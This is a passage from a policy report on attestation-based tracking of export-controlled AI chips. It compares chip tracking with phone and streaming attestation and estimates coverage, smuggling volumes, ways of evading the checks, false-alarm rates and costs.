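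This addresses the Chinese complaint about kill switches but not the one about tracking. The worry about kill switches has some basis. Some of the proposals described earlier, such as chips that need a licence to run, would deliberately let an outside body stop a chip. The July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act says it doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which is weaker than forbidding one. Nvidia also signs its chips' firmware, so an owner who installs an update has to trust that the company hasn't added a new function. Publishing the code for the location check would help, as would a log of approved firmware.

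Revoking a chip's certificate could also have much the same effect as switching the chip off. If cloud companies refused to rent out any chip without a valid certificate, whoever could revoke certificates could keep a working chip off the rental market. Giving chip owners a right of appeal and requiring a second body to approve any large batch of revocations would limit that power.

Industry executives told the Hindustan Times that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups said it would help Chinese competitors gain market share. Both groups have an obvious interest in saying so, but foreign buyers may well care who runs the service and what it can do to their chips.

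They would also care about outages. If a reporting service failed for a day, the regulator would lose a day's evidence, but the Johor chips would keep running. If the chips needed a fresh licence that day and couldn't get one, the data centre would lose about $49,000 in rent at $2 per chip-hour, and the tenant might lose a day of training.

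## What phones and video streaming show about device attestation

Banks, game companies and streaming services have used device attestation for years, on far more devices than any compute regulator would have to check. The phones and televisions belong to customers, some of whom want to cheat, so these businesses have already run into problems that the Johor regulator would face, including stolen keys and devices that fail a check even though nobody has tampered with them.

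### Registering a phone with a bank

Modern phones keep secret keys in protected hardware that the operating system can't read. Google has required Android phones to use this hardware for attestation since Android 8.0, as Bires notes in *Upgrading Android Attestation* (2022).

A bank could use the feature, Android Key Attestation, to register a customer's phone. The first five steps below follow a description by A-SIT Plus, which develops attestation software, and the last step links the phone to an account.

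1. The customer logs in, and the bank's server sends the app a nonce.
2. The app asks the phone's secure hardware to create a new pair of keys.
3. The secure hardware issues a certificate for the new public key. It contains the nonce and describes the key, the app and the phone.
4. The app sends this certificate to the bank's server, along with the chain of certificates above it.
5. The server checks the nonce, the signatures and the phone's condition, and confirms that the chain leads to Google's root key.
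6. The bank saves the public key under the customer's account. From then on, the phone can sign payments with the private key.

Google's white paper *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) explains that the certificate shows whether the key is in secure hardware, which app asked for it, whether the operating system is genuine and how recent its security patches are. The certificate also shows whether the phone's bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, is locked. It does not identify the customer, so the bank knows the customer's name only from the login at step 1.

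The bank has to check the certificate on its own server, because a compromised phone might falsely report that it passed. This takes some effort, and few developers do it. *KeyDroid* (2025), a large survey of Android apps, found that apps requested attestation for only 0.98 per cent of the keys they created. Even that was a big increase from January 2021, when an earlier study found five apps using attestation in a sample of 112,886.

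Play Integrity is easier for developers because Google does the checking and returns a verdict. According to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, a "device" verdict means the phone is a certified model with a locked bootloader and the manufacturer's certified operating system. A "strong" verdict also requires security updates from the past year. A bank might require a strong verdict before a large transfer, while a game company might exclude players from ranked matches if their phones fail the check.

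Apple's App Attest works more like the bank's six steps. The app creates a key on the iPhone, Apple's service attests it, and the developer's server checks the result. Apple's *attestKey(_:clientDataHash:completionHandler:)* says the server can then link the key's identifier to the user. This full check happens once, when the user first sets up the app, according to guidelines from Germany's interior ministry (BMI). Later, the phone signs shorter statements at important moments, such as when the user downloads premium content.

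A developer can also include a hash of another public key in the data that App Attest covers. A-SIT Plus recommends this for linking Apple's attestation to a service's own key. The method is much like putting a cloud customer's key in a CPU's signed report.

### Deciding who can watch in 4K

Widevine, Google's system for protecting films and television programmes against copying, sorts devices into three security levels. The table combines the descriptions in ExpressPlay's *Google Widevine DRM* and Fora Soft's *Widevine L1 vs L2 vs L3*.

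| Level | Work done in protected hardware | Typical devices | Usual video quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Decryption and video processing | Android devices with suitable hardware | HD or 4K |
| L2 | Decryption only | Almost none | Rarely relevant |
| L3 | None | Desktop browsers and some Android devices | 480p to 1080p, depending on the service |

The service encrypts each video quality with a different key, and then decides which keys to release:

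1. The viewer logs in, and the service checks the subscription.
2. The service signs a token listing the keys that the account may have and the lowest security level allowed for each.
3. The player sends the token to a licence server, with evidence of the device's level.
4. The licence server releases only the keys for which both the account and the device qualify.

A household with one premium subscription might therefore get 4K on its television and 480p in a laptop browser. Axinom's *Security* explains that outsiders can't create a valid token, so a secure device without a subscription gets nothing. Microsoft's competing system adds a check on the device. According to Microsoft's *Security Level*, the licence states a minimum security level, and a device below that level won't play the video.

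Streaming services can enforce their decision because they hold keys that the device needs. The Johor regulator could not enforce a decision about an H100 this way unless the chip also needed a licence.

The levels also give a service an alternative to refusing a customer completely. A compute regulator could do the same, for instance by letting chips with valid attestations report once a month and inspecting buildings with older or unverifiable chips more often.

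### Leaked keys and Google's response

Phone manufacturers originally received secret attestation keys from Google and loaded them onto phones at the factory. Many phones had to share each key so that apps couldn't use it to track people. Google's *9.11. Keys and Credentials* lets a manufacturer meet this rule by using a single key for a model until the manufacturer has made at least 100,000 units.

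Some manufacturers failed to protect their phones' attestation keys, according to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*. Someone with a leaked key could make an altered phone look like a certified one until Google revoked the key. But revocation also affected every honest owner whose phone shared that key, perhaps 100,000 people or more.

Google (2019) found its method of publishing revocations too inflexible and replaced it with a single public list. Each entry records whether Google has revoked a key permanently or only suspended it, and can include a reason, such as a leak or a software flaw. The list protects only services that check it. For apps that use Play Integrity, Google (2024) said it would adjust the verdicts itself when it found evidence of compromised keys, without developers having to do anything.

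In March 2022, Bires announced a more thorough change, Remote Key Provisioning:

1. Each phone creates its own permanent key pair, and the factory sends only the public key to Google.
2. The phone creates temporary attestation keys and uses its permanent private key to sign a request for certificates.
3. Google checks the request and returns short-lived certificates. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app.
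4. When the certificates expire, the phone asks for more. Google can refuse if it knows that the phone's software is compromised.

No secret key leaves the phone, so there is no factory copy to lose. Google can also revoke one phone's key without affecting other phones. Google divides the work between servers so that it can't link an attestation key to the phone that requested it.

The certificates originally lasted up to two months. By August 2026, phones were replacing their attestation keys every 14 days.

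The changeover has been slow. Bires expected Android 13 to require the new method, but Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says it was still optional under the policy for Android 15. Only phones that launch with Android 16 use it exclusively. Phones with factory keys can't replace those keys and will stay in use for years.

Google also had to introduce a new root key in 2026. It told developers to accept the new root by January, and phones with remotely provisioned keys had to use it exclusively by 10 April. Older phones stayed on the old root, so services must accept both. A verifier for AI chips would need a similar way to change roots without suddenly rejecting older hardware.

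Google says it typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. It may wait longer if many phones would be affected or if it can safely send them new keys. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that leaked keys offered for sale often keep working for a few days to a couple of weeks.

Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that Licel sees keys in malicious use an average of two months before Google revokes them. Licel sells a service that detects such keys, so it has an interest in making the delay sound serious. Its claim and Google's could still both be true, because Google counts from the day it discovers a leak, and criminals may have been using the key for weeks by then.

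### Fraud on genuine phones

Most large-scale fraudsters don't need a leaked key. A-SIT Plus points out that they would have to keep finding keys that Google hadn't revoked, and that phishing and other ways of tricking people are cheaper. A customer who is tricked into giving away a password or making a payment may be using a genuine phone, and someone who opens an account in a false name may be too.

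Apple offers a second tool, DeviceCheck, alongside App Attest. Apple's *Mitigate fraud with App Attest and DeviceCheck* says DeviceCheck helps developers distinguish customers who received premium content properly from those who got it "through illegitimate means". This suggests that some customers with genuine iPhones are dishonest. Neither Apple's description nor A-SIT Plus's account says how many fraudulent accounts come from genuine phones.

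According to Google's white paper, secure hardware can stop someone from copying a key to another phone, but malware on the original phone can enable impersonation that is "virtually undetectable" to the service at the other end. Google therefore recommends a PIN or fingerprint check as well as attestation.

Honest customers sometimes fail security checks too. In July 2026, an Android 17 update left some Pixel owners unable to make contactless payments. Google Wallet showed an error saying that their phones didn't meet its security requirements, although the phones still passed Play Integrity, according to Android Authority's *Google Wallet broken on your Pixel?* (2026). A factory reset didn't help. Google fixed the fault on its servers but didn't publicly explain it, and owners had to allow up to 24 hours for the fix to take effect.

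### Shutting out other operating systems

People who replace their phone's operating system often lose access to banking apps. Google doesn't certify GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, so it fails Play Integrity's device check however secure it may be.

The problem has grown since May 2025, when Google moved all apps to verdicts that require hardware evidence from phones running Android 13 or later. Before that, developers could choose whether to require it, as Android Authority explains, and some modified phones could pass the weaker checks.

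Two disputes occurred in the second half of 2026. In August, GrapheneOS accused the financial app Revolut of deliberately locking out GrapheneOS users. Horne (2026), in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*, reports that, according to GrapheneOS, Revolut cited security as its reason. GrapheneOS replied that Revolut still supported Android 9, which dates from 2018.

Customers of the Dutch bank ASN reported that its app had intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment service, since an update in mid-October. The app still opened and showed their accounts. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) bases this on users' posts and reports finding no announcement from the bank by 8 November.

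Government apps have drawn the same complaint. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a public discussion about the EU's age-verification app, a participant urges the developers to drop plans to use Google's and Apple's checks.

Google and Apple defend attestation mainly as protection against fraud and tampering. Google calls it a backbone of trust in Android and says its verdicts help developers decide how far to trust a device. Apple says App Attest lets developers block unauthorised changes to their apps and content. Banks benefit from these protections because they can't examine customers' phones and may have to refund stolen money.

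GrapheneOS has a fair point about old phones, however. Google requires recent security updates only for the strong verdict on Android 13 and later, so an app might accept an Android 9 phone without recent updates and reject a fully updated GrapheneOS phone. The check tests partly for security and partly for whether Google has certified the product.

Several makers of alternative systems want to build their own check, called UnifiedAttestation. The phone maker Volla leads the group, whose members would test and certify one another's devices. According to Galaxus' *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment*, technical work had only just begun in March 2026, and banks would have to change their apps to use the check. GrapheneOS also opposes this plan, because phone companies would still decide which systems people could use. In a post quoted in Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?*,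 it said Play Integrity should be "regulated out of existence". It wants governments and banks to instead publish security standards that even small projects could meet, with free certification.

A chip regulator could cause similar trouble by accepting only Nvidia's certificates and approved firmware. A data centre might have a good reason to use another maker's accelerators or to delay a firmware update. According to Google's documentation, a certificate chain with a different root means that Google makes no claim about the key, not that the key is compromised. The regulator could sensibly take the same approach by treating chips that fail its check as unverified and sending an inspector, without assuming that their owner is hiding something.

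### How far the comparison holds

Some differences make a regulator's task easier than a bank's, while others make it much harder.

| | Phones | Data-centre chips | Effect on the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Billions of users worldwide | Far fewer, in large groups | It could register every chip |
| Keys | Shared or temporary, to protect privacy | A permanent key for each GPU | It can count chips and reject one without affecting others |
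| Value of cheating | Use of a modified phone, or money from fraud | About $17,500 a year in rent per chip at $2 an hour, and access to restricted hardware | It should expect better-funded attackers |
| Physical access | Owners have it, but few have a laboratory | Owners can keep thousands of chips for years | It can't rely on remote checks alone |
| Users | Usually one person | Many tenants, sometimes on the same day | It must repeat the link to an account at each handover |

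Privacy explains much of the difference between Android's and Nvidia's keys. If Nvidia had followed Android's original rule, all 1,024 Johor chips could have shared one key with nearly 99,000 others. Google's *Key and ID attestation* describes a separate Android function for proving a device's serial number or a phone's unique IMEI number, which is closer to what a chip register needs. Companies may want privacy too, but they have a weaker claim to it for a rack of export-controlled chips than a person has for a phone.

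How quickly Google revokes leaked phone keys is a poor guide to how quickly anyone would notice a stolen chip key. Google finds leaks by analysing attestation data, searching public websites and listening to researchers, and a key that criminals use on thousands of phones is easy to notice. If the Johor operator extracted 1,024 chip keys and used each one only to answer the regulator's daily challenge, the traffic would look normal, and the regulator would need inspectors to find the theft. A-SIT Plus says leaked keys matter most when the attacker controls the device and can limit how often each key appears, which describes a dishonest data centre almost exactly.

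An attestation scheme for AI chips would also need a revocation plan in place before the first key leaked. Google can give many newer phones fresh attestation keys, but the H100's device key is fixed in the chip's fuses. If researchers found a flaw that let anyone with an H100 extract its key, Nvidia would have to revoke the certificates of every affected chip, including chips with honest owners, or leave keys in use that it knew could be extracted. A temporary "suspended" status, like the one on Google's list, would give inspectors time to visit the most important sites while honest data centres kept renting out their chips.

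Short-lived certificates would help with smaller incidents. If each chip needed a new certificate every 14 days, the Johor rental would need about 26,700 certificates a year, which an ordinary server could easily issue. A smuggled chip would have no valid certificate after two weeks at most.

But someone who has extracted the chip's permanent key could keep asking for new certificates. The verifier should therefore renew a certificate only if the chip has also passed a recent location check and an inspector has seen it within, say, the past year. Data centres with no outside connection would need a different arrangement.

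Apple uses one full check followed by many short ones, and this approach would suit cloud rentals. When a tenant took over a server, the regulator could ask for complete attestations and a fresh signature from the tenant's key. After that, a short signed answer each day would be enough until the next handover or reset.

Banks keep monitoring an account after registering the phone, because a genuine device can belong to a thief. Victims usually report missing money, which also helps the bank. A tenant that had secretly lent out its servers wouldn't report it, so the Johor regulator would have to do all the monitoring itself.

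## How much computing power the checks would cover

A little over half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was in Nvidia chips that can already sign an attestation. The rest was in other companies' chips, older Nvidia chips, or chips in China.

### Which chips could take part

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chip makers had sold as much computing power as about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), by peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

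| Chips | Million H100e | Part in a US scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell, outside China | About 7.5 | Can attest now, but location checks would need an update |
| Nvidia Hopper, outside China | About 4 | Can attest now, but location checks would need an update |
| Google TPU | Almost 4 | Would need Google's certificates and reference values, and perhaps new firmware |
| Amazon Trainium2 | About 0.9 | Would need the same from Amazon |
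| AMD Instinct | More than 0.5 | Would need the same from AMD |
| Nvidia A100 | About 0.3 | Probably can't attest |
| Nvidia chips for the Chinese market | About 0.4 | Some might be able to attest, but their owners are unlikely to agree |
| Huawei Ascend | About 0.7 | Outside any US scheme |

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites Nvidia's statement that it had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The paper's own model, based on revenue and prices, gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that a Blackwell chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s.

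The rows add up to only about 18 million because Nvidia's count stops in October and the AMD figure covers four quarters. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and some have been off by more. In March 2026, for example, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog*.

A chip that can attest does not necessarily take part. Fleet Intelligence's 100,000 GPUs equal only about 1.4 per cent of the seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped.

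Not all chips that have been sold are running. Epoch AI estimates the operating total at 16 million H100e, assuming that a chip takes three months to go into service. On that assumption, a fifth of the computing power sold would have been in storage or waiting for installation, where a landmark server can't reach it.

Coverage also depends on whom the rules apply to. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese customers own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The remaining 24 per cent includes American neoclouds, so Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds outside the United States applies to less than that. The Chip Security Act could reach further, because the five companies have data centres abroad. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip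 Owners* doesn't record where chips are, so it can't show how many the Act would cover.

The Act would apply to chips before export, so it apparently wouldn't cover those already abroad. This gap will matter less as the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips sold by December 2027 would provide only about 30 per cent of the world's computing power a year later. Growth may be slowing, although TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-2Q26* (2026) still forecasts that AI server shipments will rise by about 30 per cent in 2026.

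### Chips already diverted

Smugglers may have taken about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power into China by the end of 2025, according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The paper compares this figure with earlier estimates from CNAS and from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
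| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

These estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about how many sellers China has and how much each sells.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It added up the known cases, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the result to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave a median of about 700,000. The agreement between the two medians is somewhat reassuring, but both ranges are very wide.

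The weakest estimate is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, although a footnote puts the upper end at 60 per cent. For the same number of known cases, a 10 per cent share would imply eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent share.

The total for the known cases, about 282,000 H100e, is also uncertain. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 per cent of it. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the at least 136,000 GPUs the company imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of Megaspeed's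 chips may have gone to China.

Smaller cases can be better documented. Fortune (2026) describes one in which prosecutors said a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, helped send 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. A location check based on attestation probably wouldn't have caught these chips, because the A100 is an older model.

New checks could only reduce future smuggling. They won't recover chips already in China, since the owners have no reason to install an update that would expose them. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s entered China in 2025, and that roughly half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, which can attest. Its figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is the problem the November rule addresses.

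### Ways around the checks

In the last column, a binding joins the two kinds of check.

| Evasion | Location checks | Customer checks | Joined record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | Would expose them if every chip had to check in | Might expose a front company before the sale | Would also show which account last had the chips |
| Concealed ownership | No | Sometimes, if filings reveal the link | No, but would show which chips were involved once someone found the owner |
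| Unrecorded resale of rented capacity | No | Rarely | Only if the new user couldn't use the tenant's key |
| Use split among providers | No | Only if providers share their records | Yes, if one body holds all the records and knows the real owner |
| Access to finished models in place of chips | No | Only if the company selling access checks its customers | No |

Joining the records would help most when a customer splits its computing among several providers, since each provider might have a correct customer file and still see only a small job.

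Nothing in the table does much to control access to finished models. A company in Shenzhen could pay to use an American model over the internet, or download an open one, without renting any chips for training. It could also train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, which Ansari lists among the ways around compute thresholds. The chips that produced the answers would belong to the larger model's developer and would pass every check.

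### A hundred alarms a day

Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips every day, and a compliant chip fails the check 0.1 per cent of the time because of a network fault or a slow reply. That would produce about 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If someone stole an eight-chip server, its eight alarms would be hard to spot among about 100 false ones.

Repeating the check would make it much easier to tell stolen chips from honest ones, because stolen chips would fail every time. If failures were random, an honest chip would have a one-in-a-million chance of failing two days in a row, so the regulator would see a double failure from an honest chip about once every ten days.

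Grouping the results by site also helps. If the 100,000 chips were at 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, each site would average one false alarm a day, and eight or more at one site in a day would be very unusual.

| Rule for investigating | False alarms a year, if errors are random |
|---|---|
| Any failed check | 36,500 |
| The same chip fails two days in a row | About 37 |
| At least eight chips at one site fail on the same day | About 0.4 |

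The regulator would need both of the stricter rules. The site limit would reveal a large theft on the first day, but a thief who took only four chips from a site would probably stay below it. The two-day rule would catch that theft, because the four chips would keep failing their checks. If a whole site stopped responding, the regulator could treat the 1,000 alarms as one incident and call the operator. Most such incidents would be power cuts or broken cables, although a theft of all the site's chips would look the same at first.

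Unlike a chip that fails at random, a broken chip fails every day until someone replaces it. At the yearly replacement rate of 0.45 per cent that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 450 of the 100,000 chips would break each year. These would far outnumber the 37 coincidences, and more frequent checks wouldn't remove them. The operator would have to explain each one, for instance by returning the faulty chip to the manufacturer and sending the regulator the receipt.

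Follow-up under the two-day rule would cost about $195,000 a year, or $2 a chip, if each of the 487 cases took $100 of an analyst's time and one in ten led to a site visit at $3,000, about what the export-auditor proposal allows. Sending an inspector to all 36,500 original alarms would cost about $110 million.

Checking all seven million Hopper and Blackwell chips with the cheaper approach would cost roughly $14 million a year. But the 0.1 per cent error rate is an assumption, and a trial would have to measure how often compliant chips fail the checks, and for how long. If an entire region had poor connections, chips there would tend to fail at the same time, and the regulator would need a different rule.

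### What the checks might gain and cost

Supporters mainly expect the checks to deter smugglers. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that location checks would make evasion harder, more expensive and easier to detect. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect because no government has yet required such checks.

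Resale prices give some idea of how strong the deterrent would have to be. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, and lists one case in which a broker's chips cost about $50 million and sold for $103 million. At that markup, leaving aside other costs and the risk of prison, the authorities would have to seize more than half of shipments before the trade lost money. A location check could lead investigators to the buyer and stop the next order, though it wouldn't seize any chips itself. The threat of prison or of losing access to chips would probably deter a large cloud company more than a broker who could start again under another name.

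Easier licensing is also hypothetical so far. If BIS could confirm that earlier shipments had stayed where they should, it might approve the next one faster or exempt it from needing a licence. The closest precedent was the programme for approved data centres, which the November rule removed.

Estimates support the claim that the checks would make audits cheaper, but no trial has tested it. Landmarks for seven million chips would cost about $0.36 to $1.80 per chip each year, based on Avellar and Grunewald's figures. Adding $2 for follow-up and the $2.50 that the export-auditor proposal allows for site visits brings the total to at most about $6.30, for a chip that cost around $25,000. Auditors could then use remote checks to decide which buildings to visit first.

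Checking customers would probably cost more than checking chips. If a thorough ownership investigation cost $50,000, that would equal about 3 per cent of one month's rent from the Johor company, but more than four months' rent from a customer with a single eight-chip server. The rules would therefore need a size threshold, even though it would give dishonest customers a reason to split their orders. The slowdown in computing is better known because Nvidia has measured it, but it applies mainly to confidential computing, not to attestation alone.

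The loss of privacy depends on which records the regulator keeps. Dorsey argues that a timed check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. That is a fair defence of the location check, but a record linking the check to a verified customer would also show who rented the chips and when. How many customers would object or move their work elsewhere is unknown.

The chip industry warns that tracking would lead buyers to turn to other suppliers. The available figures cover the effects of US sales restrictions, which are harsher than tracking. Epoch AI reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power after the United States tightened controls on the H20, at least by the chips' rated speed. There was little sign of such a shift outside China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) assigns all Huawei AI chips to Chinese customers because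 it found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

The limited supply of Chinese chips was part of the reason. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of about 2.96 million H100s and Huawei the equivalent of about 132,000, according to a chart from Voronoi, a data-visualisation site. A Malaysian data centre operator that disliked the checks would have struggled to buy 1,024 H100s' worth of Chinese chips on short notice. That may be easier in a few years, since TrendForce reports solid growth in 2026 at both Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip maker.
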